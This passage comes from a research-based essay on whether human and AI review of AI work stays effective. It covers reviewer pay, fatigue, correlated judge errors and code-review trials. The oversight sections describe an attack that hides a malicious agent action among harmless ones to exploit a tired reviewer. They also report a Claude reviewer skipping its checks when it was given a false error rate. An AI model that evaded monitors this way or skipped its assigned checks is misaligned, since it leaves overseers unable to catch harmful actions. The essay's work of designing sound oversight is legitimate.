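| 1% | $125 | 8 | about $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | 0.8 | about $1.6 million |

The required pay grows like 1/*p* because the employer also pays *R* for all the answers the AI got right. At an error rate of 1 percent, the reviewer spends only $125 worth of effort for each error caught. If an error does $8,000 of damage, the checking is well worth doing, but an employer that has to pay $15,600 per error caught will not pay for it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways an organisation might respond: delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

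*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay depends only on whether answers are correct, no payment rule avoids the problem, although the minimum pay under the best rules grows only like the logarithm of 1/*p*. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 0.1 percent multiplies 1/*p* by a hundred but its logarithm by only three, so a better payment rule might save a lot of money. The proof also requires a single rule to work at every error rate, so a rule designed for a known error rate might cost less.

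The result also doesn't cover a bonus for each confirmed correction. At an error rate of 1 percent, a $125 bonus for each AI mistake the reviewer fixes would cost the employer an average of only $1 per item. But the reviewer would earn a bonus only once every 125 items on average, and somebody would have to confirm each correction.

Yin and colleagues propose making errors common enough that reviewers have reason to look for them. On a small share of items for which the employer already knows the right answer, it shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus for each one corrected. In the example above, suppose 5 percent of items are planted and the bonus is $25. A careful reviewer earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25, or $1 per item, which just covers the effort. This incentive does not depend on the AI's own error rate. Besides the bonuses, the employer pays to prepare the planted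 items and loses the time the reviewer spends on them.

The scheme works only if reviewers understand it, respond to money as assumed in the model, and cannot recognise a planted item without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI really made, since invented ones may look odd. Their model also has no false alarms, but a real reviewer seeking bonuses might "correct" answers that were right. They tried the scheme on survey and protein data but simulated the reviewers' behaviour with an assumed formula, so whether people would respond this way is still untested.

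### Sending people fewer items

Fatigue is a separate problem from pay, since even a motivated reviewer has limited attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) cites fatigue as one of OpenAI's reasons for letting a second agent approve actions in place of the user. A less drastic response is to send people fewer items to review.

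In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a system that sends an AI agent's proposed actions to a human reviewer if their risk exceeds a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. If the threshold is too high, the software lets dangerous actions through without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer is tired by the time many of them arrive. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the system was safest when it sent only some of the actions to the reviewer. Sending all of them let 57 percent of dangerous actions through, compared with 42 percent when it sent 64 percent of actions.

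An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Turan measured the software's risk scores on 125 hand-labelled actions but assumed the fatigue curve, and the peak follows from that assumption. Three language-model personas, rather than people, produced the reported agreement of 0.52 about which actions are risky, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two-thirds of the actions were labelled as needing approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work, so the best escalation rate would differ in practice.

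Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, which is some evidence for the downward slope. But they caught about 17 percent at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at 100 percent. Giving reviewers fewer requests will help much less if they hardly check even when fresh.

### AI reviewers can skip the check too

A model doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does, but it may still skip checks as not worth the time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Some briefs contained one planted error. The model could look up each figure, and its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

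When the reviewer was told truthfully that the error rate was 2 percent, it checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 5 percent it checked every figure about half the time, and from 10 percent upwards it always did. Checking nothing at 2 percent was reasonable on the terms given, because the expected loss from a missed error was only 12 minutes. The danger is that the stated rate may be wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the rate was 3 percent and it was really 30 percent, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5 percent of the 40. None survived when the reviewer was told the true rate. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the stated rate unverified and then checked nothing.

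An organisation that replaces a nominal human reviewer with a model could therefore find that the model's review is also nominal. The fault is easier to correct in a model, though, because software can count the model's lookups and require all nine, which nobody can do with a person's attention. Leaving out the drafter's error rate may also be enough, since the reviewer checked every line of all 20 briefs in a separate part of the experiment where it was told nothing about the drafter. These results come from a single model with the costs written into its instructions, so other AI reviewers may behave differently.

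### Removal or repair

Nominal review does harm if colleagues become less careful because they believe somebody is checking. An organisation that finds it should either remove the reviewers or make their work effective, but the finding alone doesn't show which is better. Several changes besides bonuses and lighter workloads could make review more effective. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI when they must decide before they see its recommendation. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests for approval should show important or unexpected actions and whether the user could undo them. Each change has a drawback, such as the extra time a person needs to decide independently.

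The earlier worked example shows how the choice depends on that cost. A review cost $10, 2 percent of items were faulty, and each missed fault did $8,000 of damage, of which the company bore 30 percent. Suppose reviewers have stopped paying attention and their added detection is only 0.5 percent. Each review then prevents $0.80 of harm, so ending review is better for everyone than leaving it as it is. If a repair raised the cost of a review to $15 and restored added detection to the original 15 percent, each review would prevent $24 of harm, $7.20 of it the company's own. Repair would then be best for society, but the company would still remove the reviewers. If the repair raised the cost to $30, removal would be best for society too.

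The company has more reason to repair its review process where faults are concentrated. In the group of items with an 11 percent fault rate, a repaired review would prevent $132 of harm, $39.60 of which the company would have borne. The company would gain by paying $15 for each of these reviews, even as it stopped reviewing the other items.

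## Judging whether an automated check is good enough

An organisation that wants to replace its reviewers with an automated check needs evidence that the check can work alone. A claim that the check is adequate is meaningful only if it specifies the class of errors, the detection target, the false-alarm rate the organisation will accept, and the conditions of use. For example, a platform might claim that, on English-language posts like those of the past month, its software catches at least 95 percent of credible threats of violence and wrongly flags at most 2 percent of acceptable posts.

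A platform's claim about how well its software detects prohibited posts has to name the type of post, or success with spam can make up for failure with threats. The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because software that flags every post has a perfect detection rate. It has to state the test conditions too, because an average over all languages can hide poor performance in one, and software that works on ordinary posts may fail against people who are trying to fool it. The platform has to set the detection target before the test, or it can settle for whatever the software achieves.

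Human reviewers should be judged by the same questions. If nobody knows what share of threats the current reviewers catch, testing only the software cannot show whether replacing them would make oversight worse. The software may fall short of its target and still catch more threats than the reviewers do, although keeping both might be better still.

### Separating skill from strictness

Any reviewer can catch more errors by flagging more items, so a higher detection rate does not always mean a better check. The sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime") separates the ability to tell good items from bad ones from the willingness to flag them:

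*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

In this model, a check gives every item a suspicion score and flags everything above a cut-off. The scores of acceptable items form a bell curve, and the scores of faulty items form a curve of the same width centred on a higher score. *d′* is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off changes the shares of faulty and acceptable items that are flagged, but not *d′*. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(5%) is −1.645 and *z*(95%) is 1.645.

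Suppose one check catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 20 percent of acceptable items, while a second catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable items. *d′* is about 2.12 for the first check and 2.49 for the second, so the second is better at telling good items from bad, although it currently catches fewer errors. If the second check used a lower cut-off, so that it also flagged 20 percent of acceptable items, it would catch 95 percent of the errors.

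*d′* can also measure what a check adds to people's ability. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe an invented organisation whose reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of acceptable items. The reviewers catch 50.0 percent of errors alone and 91.1 percent with an automated checker. Their *d′* is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 alone and 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 with the checker. When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their *d′* values add. The squares here are 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25.

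The checker's own *d′* is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. At the same false-alarm rate, the checker alone would catch about 80 percent of errors. An employer deciding whether to keep the reviewers needs to know that they raise detection from about 80 to 91 percent. In practice the employer should measure the checker's performance instead of inferring it by subtraction, and Gan and Gan suggest doing this by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If people using the checker do worse than the sum of squares predicts, they and the checker may be relying on overlapping evidence, or they may be deferring to the checker when they should not.

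Small tests give only rough estimates of *d′*. With 100 faulty and 100 acceptable cases, the standard error of *d′* for these reviewers working alone is about 0.25. A team that caught 50 percent of the faulty cases could plausibly have a true detection rate between 31 and 69 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan calculate that testing 400 acceptable cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16, because 100 acceptable cases produce too few false alarms to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. *d′* is also misleading if the two curves have different widths or if a tester combines several classes of error.

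### What a clean trial can rule out

A trial with no failures can still be weak evidence that the check is reliable. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* items without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

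| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed if none fails | Items needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Having people confirm 30,000 verdicts at $10 each would cost $300,000. A platform that handles millions of posts can afford this, since having people review every post would cost far more. A small software company probably cannot, and might instead count the code changes it had to reverse. But even a count of zero would not rule out faults that nobody noticed.

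Which items a tester should count depends on the claim being tested. To show that a check misses fewer than 1 in 100 threats, a tester needs to run it on about 300 real threats and find that it catches all of them. If one post in 500 is a threat, people would have to read about 150,000 posts to find that many. Testing with seeded errors takes much less work, but it measures detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

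Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, the same result raises the odds of the lower rate by less than 3 percent, while a single harmful answer would nearly double the odds of the higher rate. A modest trial can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur adds that a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. If an attack would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by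 nine.

A detection target for a named class of errors also doesn't cover errors that nobody has thought to name. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that updates, during testing, an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of unsafe failure not yet seen. Testers stop once the bound falls below a threshold they chose beforehand. The basic guarantee assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it applies to real use only if the inputs there come from the same distribution. That is a poor assumption when people are looking for weaknesses.

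### When two checkers miss the same errors

An organisation could add a second model to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each model alone misses 10 percent of threats. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of threats, or 10 in 1,000, get past both. If the second model misses 60 percent of the threats that the first one missed, 60 in 1,000 get through. That is fewer than the 100 that would get through with one model, but six times as many as an organisation that assumed independence would expect.

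In this example the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.56, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same average correlation among three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

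*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model used as an automated check is therefore likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

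Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by having nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model scored higher against the answer key. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so the overlap could differ in code review or moderation.

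Shared errors make a unanimous verdict much less reassuring. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average error correlation was 0.39. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. Independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

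Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.34. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 when they paired leading models with small open ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and a panel that included them was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

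Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty answer keys, because two judges who answer correctly will both appear to err if the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. However, they ran that test on five weaker models, each prompted in two ways, which made so many real errors that a few bad labels would have little effect. The same number of bad labels could account for a large part of the apparent errors of a model that is right 92 percent of the time. The evidence still supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI they check. It does not establish the size of the penalty in their model, and it suggests that the size varies a lot between pairs of AI models.

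### Do people fail more independently?

People complement a model better if they make different mistakes from it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual claims. Three raters voted on each item. The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. People were right on 37 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong.

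Using people's corrections to make better decisions is harder. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of items, but the reverse was true on 15.5 percent, so letting people overrule the model every time would have lowered accuracy. Choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would have given 78.0 percent accuracy, against 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to approximate this with rules based on how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sides alone. The raters also became less useful after they saw Sonnet's three leading answers, as the share of its errors that they got right fell from 37 to 21 percent.

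The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that models found hard, and their raters were online workers, so the figures may not carry over to specialists. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a panel of experts and a pair of specially trained models judged 89 research pitches. Both misjudged the same 20, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, and that asking the models to reason differently did not reliably change this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose also tend to be hard for AI. The paid testers of Claude Code's permission requests also tended to miss the same dangerous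 commands that Anthropic's check missed.

A person probably adds more independent evidence than a second model of similar accuracy, provided the person decides before seeing the model's answer. How much more depends on the task, and an organisation can find out only by comparing the errors of both on the same items.

### Scoring a machine against people

That comparison requires knowing which answers are right, and organisations often have only their reviewers' past decisions to go by. Suppose those decisions were wrong on 50 of 1,000 posts. Software that judged every post correctly would score 95 percent when marked against them, while software that copied every decision, mistakes included, would score 100 percent. Because the score measures how closely the software matches the reviewers, it can't show that the software is better than they are. To show that, somebody has to look again at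 the cases where they disagree.

An automated check can seem worse than it is when the human labels used to judge it miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections of text. Judged against the sections on which they all agreed, only 2 percent of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. The researchers then asked medical experts to decide the disputed sections. By their decisions, 90 percent of GPT-5's reports were right, and it had found 71 percent of the known errors, while the average annotator had found 21 percent. An organisation that relied on the original labels would have rejected a check that found far more errors than its reviewers did.

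The new standard also had flaws. The experts could read GPT-5's comments, which may have swayed them, and when two experts judged the same section, they disagreed about a fifth of the time. The experts also saw few of the errors that neither GPT-5 nor any annotator had reported, so the true detection rates were probably lower for both. A fairer procedure hides the source of each verdict and includes a random sample of the cases where person and machine agreed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a comparison of two AI judges, added a control sample of cases that both had got right and hid the original labels from the human adjudicator. On one test, the adjudicator sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disagreements and with the other judge in one, so the original labels had understated GPT-6's lead.

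Using a second model as the adjudicator is cheaper but provides weaker evidence. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 decisions and agreed with all of them. With a sample that small, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, so the result cannot support an error rate of around 0.5 percent. The paper also notes that the two models may share errors, so even thousands of agreements would not establish the error rate.

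Sometimes people cannot supply a firm standard either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 episodes of agents' work without seeing any automated verdicts. They struggled to agree on whether an agent had complied with a written policy, and had to meet, settle on a criterion and judge again. Agreement was worse in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), where two sets of human labels for 90 astronomy items had an agreement score of only 0.17, with 0 being the level expected by chance. Two leading models scored 0.60 with each other, but without a reliable human standard this could not show that they were right. For decisions like these, an organisation has to make its rule more precise before it can say whether any check is adequate.

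Some work can be checked without a person judging each item. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Tests that run code and compare the result with a known answer also don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, though they cover only the behaviour somebody wrote a test for. No program of either kind can decide whether a post is a credible threat.

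A standard that depends on people goes out of date. Users invent new insults, programmers adopt new tools, and the organisation changes its rules, but the software can keep scoring well on last year's cases. Gan and Gan recommend regularly retesting the checker on new cases from current work, because a fall in its *d′* can reveal a failure that triggered no alarm. This means paying people to judge new cases after routine review has ended. They need to have kept enough skill to judge the cases, and they must do so without seeing the machine's verdicts, or the new standard may repeat the machine's mistakes.

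## Code review

Software companies are well placed to judge an automated check because they keep records of every change to their code, who approved it, and whether somebody later undid it. Several have used these records to argue that many changes no longer need a human reviewer.

Many companies run the approval gate described earlier through pull requests, which are requests to merge edits into shared code. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the merge button on its first pull requests, in 2008, did not work until at least one other developer had approved. This requirement was manageable when writing a change took much longer than reading it, but a coding agent can now write one in minutes.

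*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed software company that had asked its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers did not get any faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

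Open-source projects vary more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research projects, people reviewed fewer than 30 percent of the changes from contributors who run fleets of agents. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical project in its sample still merged almost nothing without review.

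### Vercel's trial

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a trial at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, to decide which changes could do without a human reviewer. The trial took place in one large codebase that contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Each pull request used to need a person's approval, and the average wait before merging was 29 hours.

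In the new system, a language model (Google's Gemini) reads the edits, title and description of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk. Styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off count as low risk. The model has to quote the relevant code before it gives a label, so that the label doesn't rest on the title alone. Each assessment costs about $0.054, and the weekly total is around $51.

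Two rules bypass the model. Changes to 100 or more files are always high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need a human reviewer. The system also never approves a first-time contributor's change without a human reviewer. If the model fails to return a valid label, the change goes to a person.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The model labelled every change, but the labels had no effect. Staff spent about three weeks improving its instructions until it was accurate enough.
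2. The label and the reasons for it appeared as a comment on each pull request, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. Low-risk changes received automatic approval. Engineers could still ask for a human review, and high-risk changes still required one.

Before the trial began, the company set three conditions for ending it. It would stop if engineers reverted more than 5.1 percent of changes (three times the usual 1.7 percent), if it had to roll back more than 7.2 deployments a week, or if the team came to oppose the system.

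Vercel now merges 58 percent of the codebase's pull requests without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway.

### What the revert counts can show

The difference between 0 and 2 reverts could easily be chance. If review had no effect on reverts, both reverts would have been in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time. Even if skipping review doubled the chance of a revert, the same result would have occurred about 8 percent of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, 671 unreviewed changes without a revert rule out a true rate above about 0.45 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large rise in reverts but not against a small one.

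Vercel also let engineers choose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, rather than assigning them at random, and the engineers may have picked the ones they were unsure about. In that case the reviewed group was riskier from the start, and the clean record was partly due to the engineers' caution. A company that abolished optional review would lose that protection.

The stop conditions were too loose to catch a modest deterioration. With 58 percent of changes skipping review, about 6 percent of those would have had to be reverted before the overall revert rate passed 5.1 percent. But Vercel also checked the skipped changes against a stricter limit of 1 percent.

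Reverts also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, such as a security hole that stays hidden for months, and faults that engineers fix with a later change instead. Poor code can accumulate through changes that are each not bad enough to revert. Agents write all the code for OpenAI's internal product, and Lopopolo reports that the team spent every Friday cleaning up that code until they automated much of the work.

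The skipped reviews might have caught some problems. Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have objected to about six of the 671, though Vercel does not say how serious such objections were. Its classifier also labels only 92 percent of security changes as high risk. The other 8 percent can go through unreviewed unless a hard rule applies or an engineer asks for a reviewer.

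Vercel sells both the agent that approves the changes and the service that handles the agent's calls to the model, so it has an interest in a favourable result. Its figures therefore need outside replication, but they include strong evidence that the old process was not working well.

Before the trial, 52 percent of approvals had no comment or explanation, and reviewers approved 18 percent of changes in under five minutes. Approval without comment is only weak evidence that nobody read the code, but if so many reviews produce no comments, requiring review of every change is a poor use of engineers' time.

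The trial also freed reviewers to look at risky changes, which appear to have received more scrutiny than before. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. Some of that rise may have come from the warning the system now puts on high-risk changes, rather than from the lighter load. But hasty approvals of high-risk changes barely declined, from 12.4 to 11.9 percent.

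One rollback during the trial involved an incident, caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled the change high risk and sent it to a human reviewer, who approved it. A single case can't establish how often reviewers miss such faults. No automatically approved change led to a rollback.

The trial mainly supports routing changes by risk. Vercel's classifier estimates how much damage a change could do, and a low-risk label is enough for approval. The results suggest that many changes are safe enough to merge without a human reviewer, but they don't show that an AI can find the faults in a dangerous change.

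### Intercom and the effect of easy changes

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, uses AI to look for faults in code changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a group of agents with separate jobs, such as checking the logic or comparing a change with its stated purpose. The system does not approve large changes and prompts engineers to split them. It now approves over 19 percent of pull requests with no human reviewer. In a pilot of just over 100 changes, engineers reverted none of those it approved.

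Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written backend code, compared with 5.39 percent of human-written backend code. These figures compare code by who wrote it, so they do not show how AI approval compares with human approval. The AI may have had easier work, so its lower revert rate does not show that it writes better code either.

Suppose engineers revert 0.2 percent of easy changes and 10 percent of hard ones, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If 3 percent of the AI's changes are hard, its revert rate is about 0.5 percent. If half of the changes people write are hard, the human revert rate is 5.1 percent. The AI looks ten times as reliable, although the two are equally reliable on changes of the same difficulty. Something similar could happen at Intercom, where agents drive over 93 percent of pull requests and people may be left with the hard ones.

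The same problem affects comparisons of AI and human approval, because companies let AI approve the changes they consider safest, such as Rewind's routine version updates. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern among open-source projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, but for only 25 percent of their bug fixes. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that AI approved 500 changes at Customer.io without a production incident, but a clean record like this is weak evidence of how the same AI would do on harder changes.

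Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every past product change that caused an outage. If every change needed human approval, that would be true however good the reviewers were. To judge them, one would also need to know how many faulty changes they stopped. Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 percent while it doubled its deployments, which is more persuasive evidence. The company changed many things at once, so AI approval may not have caused the fall, but the fall is evidence against the idea that faster merging must make a service less reliable.

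### How many bugs AI reviewers find

A fairer comparison gives the same changes to human and AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) uses 1,000 past changes that each introduced a known bug, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people discovered the other half afterwards. AI reviewers then examined each change without being told that it contained a bug.

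The best AI reviewer in the test, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, at a cost of about $3 per review. It found 64.2 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but missed about a fifth of those they had caught. Together, the AI and the human reviewers found 82.1 percent of the bugs, so the human reviewers added about 10 percentage points to what the AI found alone. That figure depends on the test's even split between bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed, and it leaves out any bug that nobody has found yet. The test did not measure false alarms.

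Human reviewers did better than the AI reviewers on problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. A company that keeps human reviewers mainly to prevent disasters may therefore be relying on them for the work where they do worst compared with AI.

The AI reviewers' bug detection rate fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on 800 changes from two large private codebases. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the edited lines, and more required knowledge of the rest of the system to find. Companies that rely on public test results may therefore overestimate how well an AI will review their own code.

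Larger changes were also harder to review, so reviewers are more likely to miss a fault in them. How much harm the fault would do depends largely on the purpose of the code. North's view that risk has almost nothing to do with size concerns this potential harm. In North's example, a twelve-line database change can take a service down, whereas thousands of lines regenerated by a program may be harmless. A good routing rule has to account for both the size of a change and the purpose of the code.

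Yang and colleagues conclude that companies can leave people out of code review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little damage. That limit may change quickly as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Opus 5, found only 47.7 percent of the bugs in the open-source changes.

There is less independent evidence about what happens to code after only an AI has reviewed it. The closest evidence comes from a study of one company by He and colleagues. As human review declined there, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out hidden defects or code becoming harder to maintain.

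*The Quiet Contributions*, a 2026 study, examined AI-written pull requests that received no discussion in popular Python projects. These pull requests made the code considerably more complex and added quality problems, yet projects merged many of them. The rejected ones had similar problems, so whoever decided what to merge does not seem to have been screening for them. The study does not establish that discussion would have led to better decisions.

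*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by coding agents with a matched set by people. The agents' code had lower odds of containing a pattern associated with security flaws (odds ratio 0.63), mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and similar secrets into the code.

### What one team lost

Reviewers do more than find bugs. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, by a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes a client's team that began to merge changes with only an AI tool's approval. As precautions, the team agreed that everyone would still hear about every pull request and that a person would always review changes to data models and to the interfaces that other programs use. It also agreed to invest in its patchy automated tests.

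Most of these precautions lasted only a few weeks. According to the developer's follow-up, Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, people under deadline pressure stopped requesting reviews even for the riskier changes. The tests never became a priority.

The AI tool was good at catching bugs, but it approved working code without further comment, whereas a colleague might have suggested a better design or mentioned that someone had already solved the problem. The team worked mostly remotely, and members gradually lost track of each other's work, which made it harder to offer help. Regular meetings did not make up for this, because the developers soon ran out of things to discuss. The same developer later found optional review less of a problem on a small team that shared an office.

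This account is one person's experience and includes no defect counts, but it suggests that a rule enforced by software is safer than an informal promise. At Vercel, an engineer in a hurry cannot merge a high-risk change without a reviewer, but nothing stopped engineers on the Atomic Object team from doing so.

Some policies try to preserve engineers' incentive to learn the code. In an interview with InfoQ (2026), an engineer named Shevchenko describes letting the official owners of a piece of code rely on AI approval when they change it. This gives other engineers a reason to learn the code well enough to become owners, but the policy does not help colleagues keep up with the owners' changes.

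### The case for ending compulsory review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the most direct argument for removing human reviewers in *The End of Code Review*. The paper claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, that having agents write code while people check it cannot last, and that compulsory human review already costs more than it is worth for most routine changes.

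The second claim has the best support. If agents keep producing more code and the number of reviewers grows slowly, either the queue lengthens or reviewers read less carefully. Monperrus expects reviewers to approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of security. The decline in written comments that He and colleagues observed fits this prediction. The 10 percent added detection in Yang and colleagues' test does not refute it, because many of the reviews in that test predate the surge in AI-written code.

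The claim about cost uses the same reasoning as the earlier worked example of the improved machine. As agents catch more faults, fewer remain for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as before. Whether human review now costs more than it saves depends on how much harm the remaining faults do, which Monperrus does not estimate. The proposal keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so in practice it is closer to Vercel's system than its title suggests.

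The weakest claim is that agents can serve every purpose of review. Monperrus argues that agents can pass on knowledge by explaining any piece of code on request. But the Atomic Object developer's problem was not knowing what colleagues were working on, and an explanation on request helps only someone who knows to ask. Monperrus accepts that informal conversation may suffer and recommends replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, but these would take up some of the time saved.

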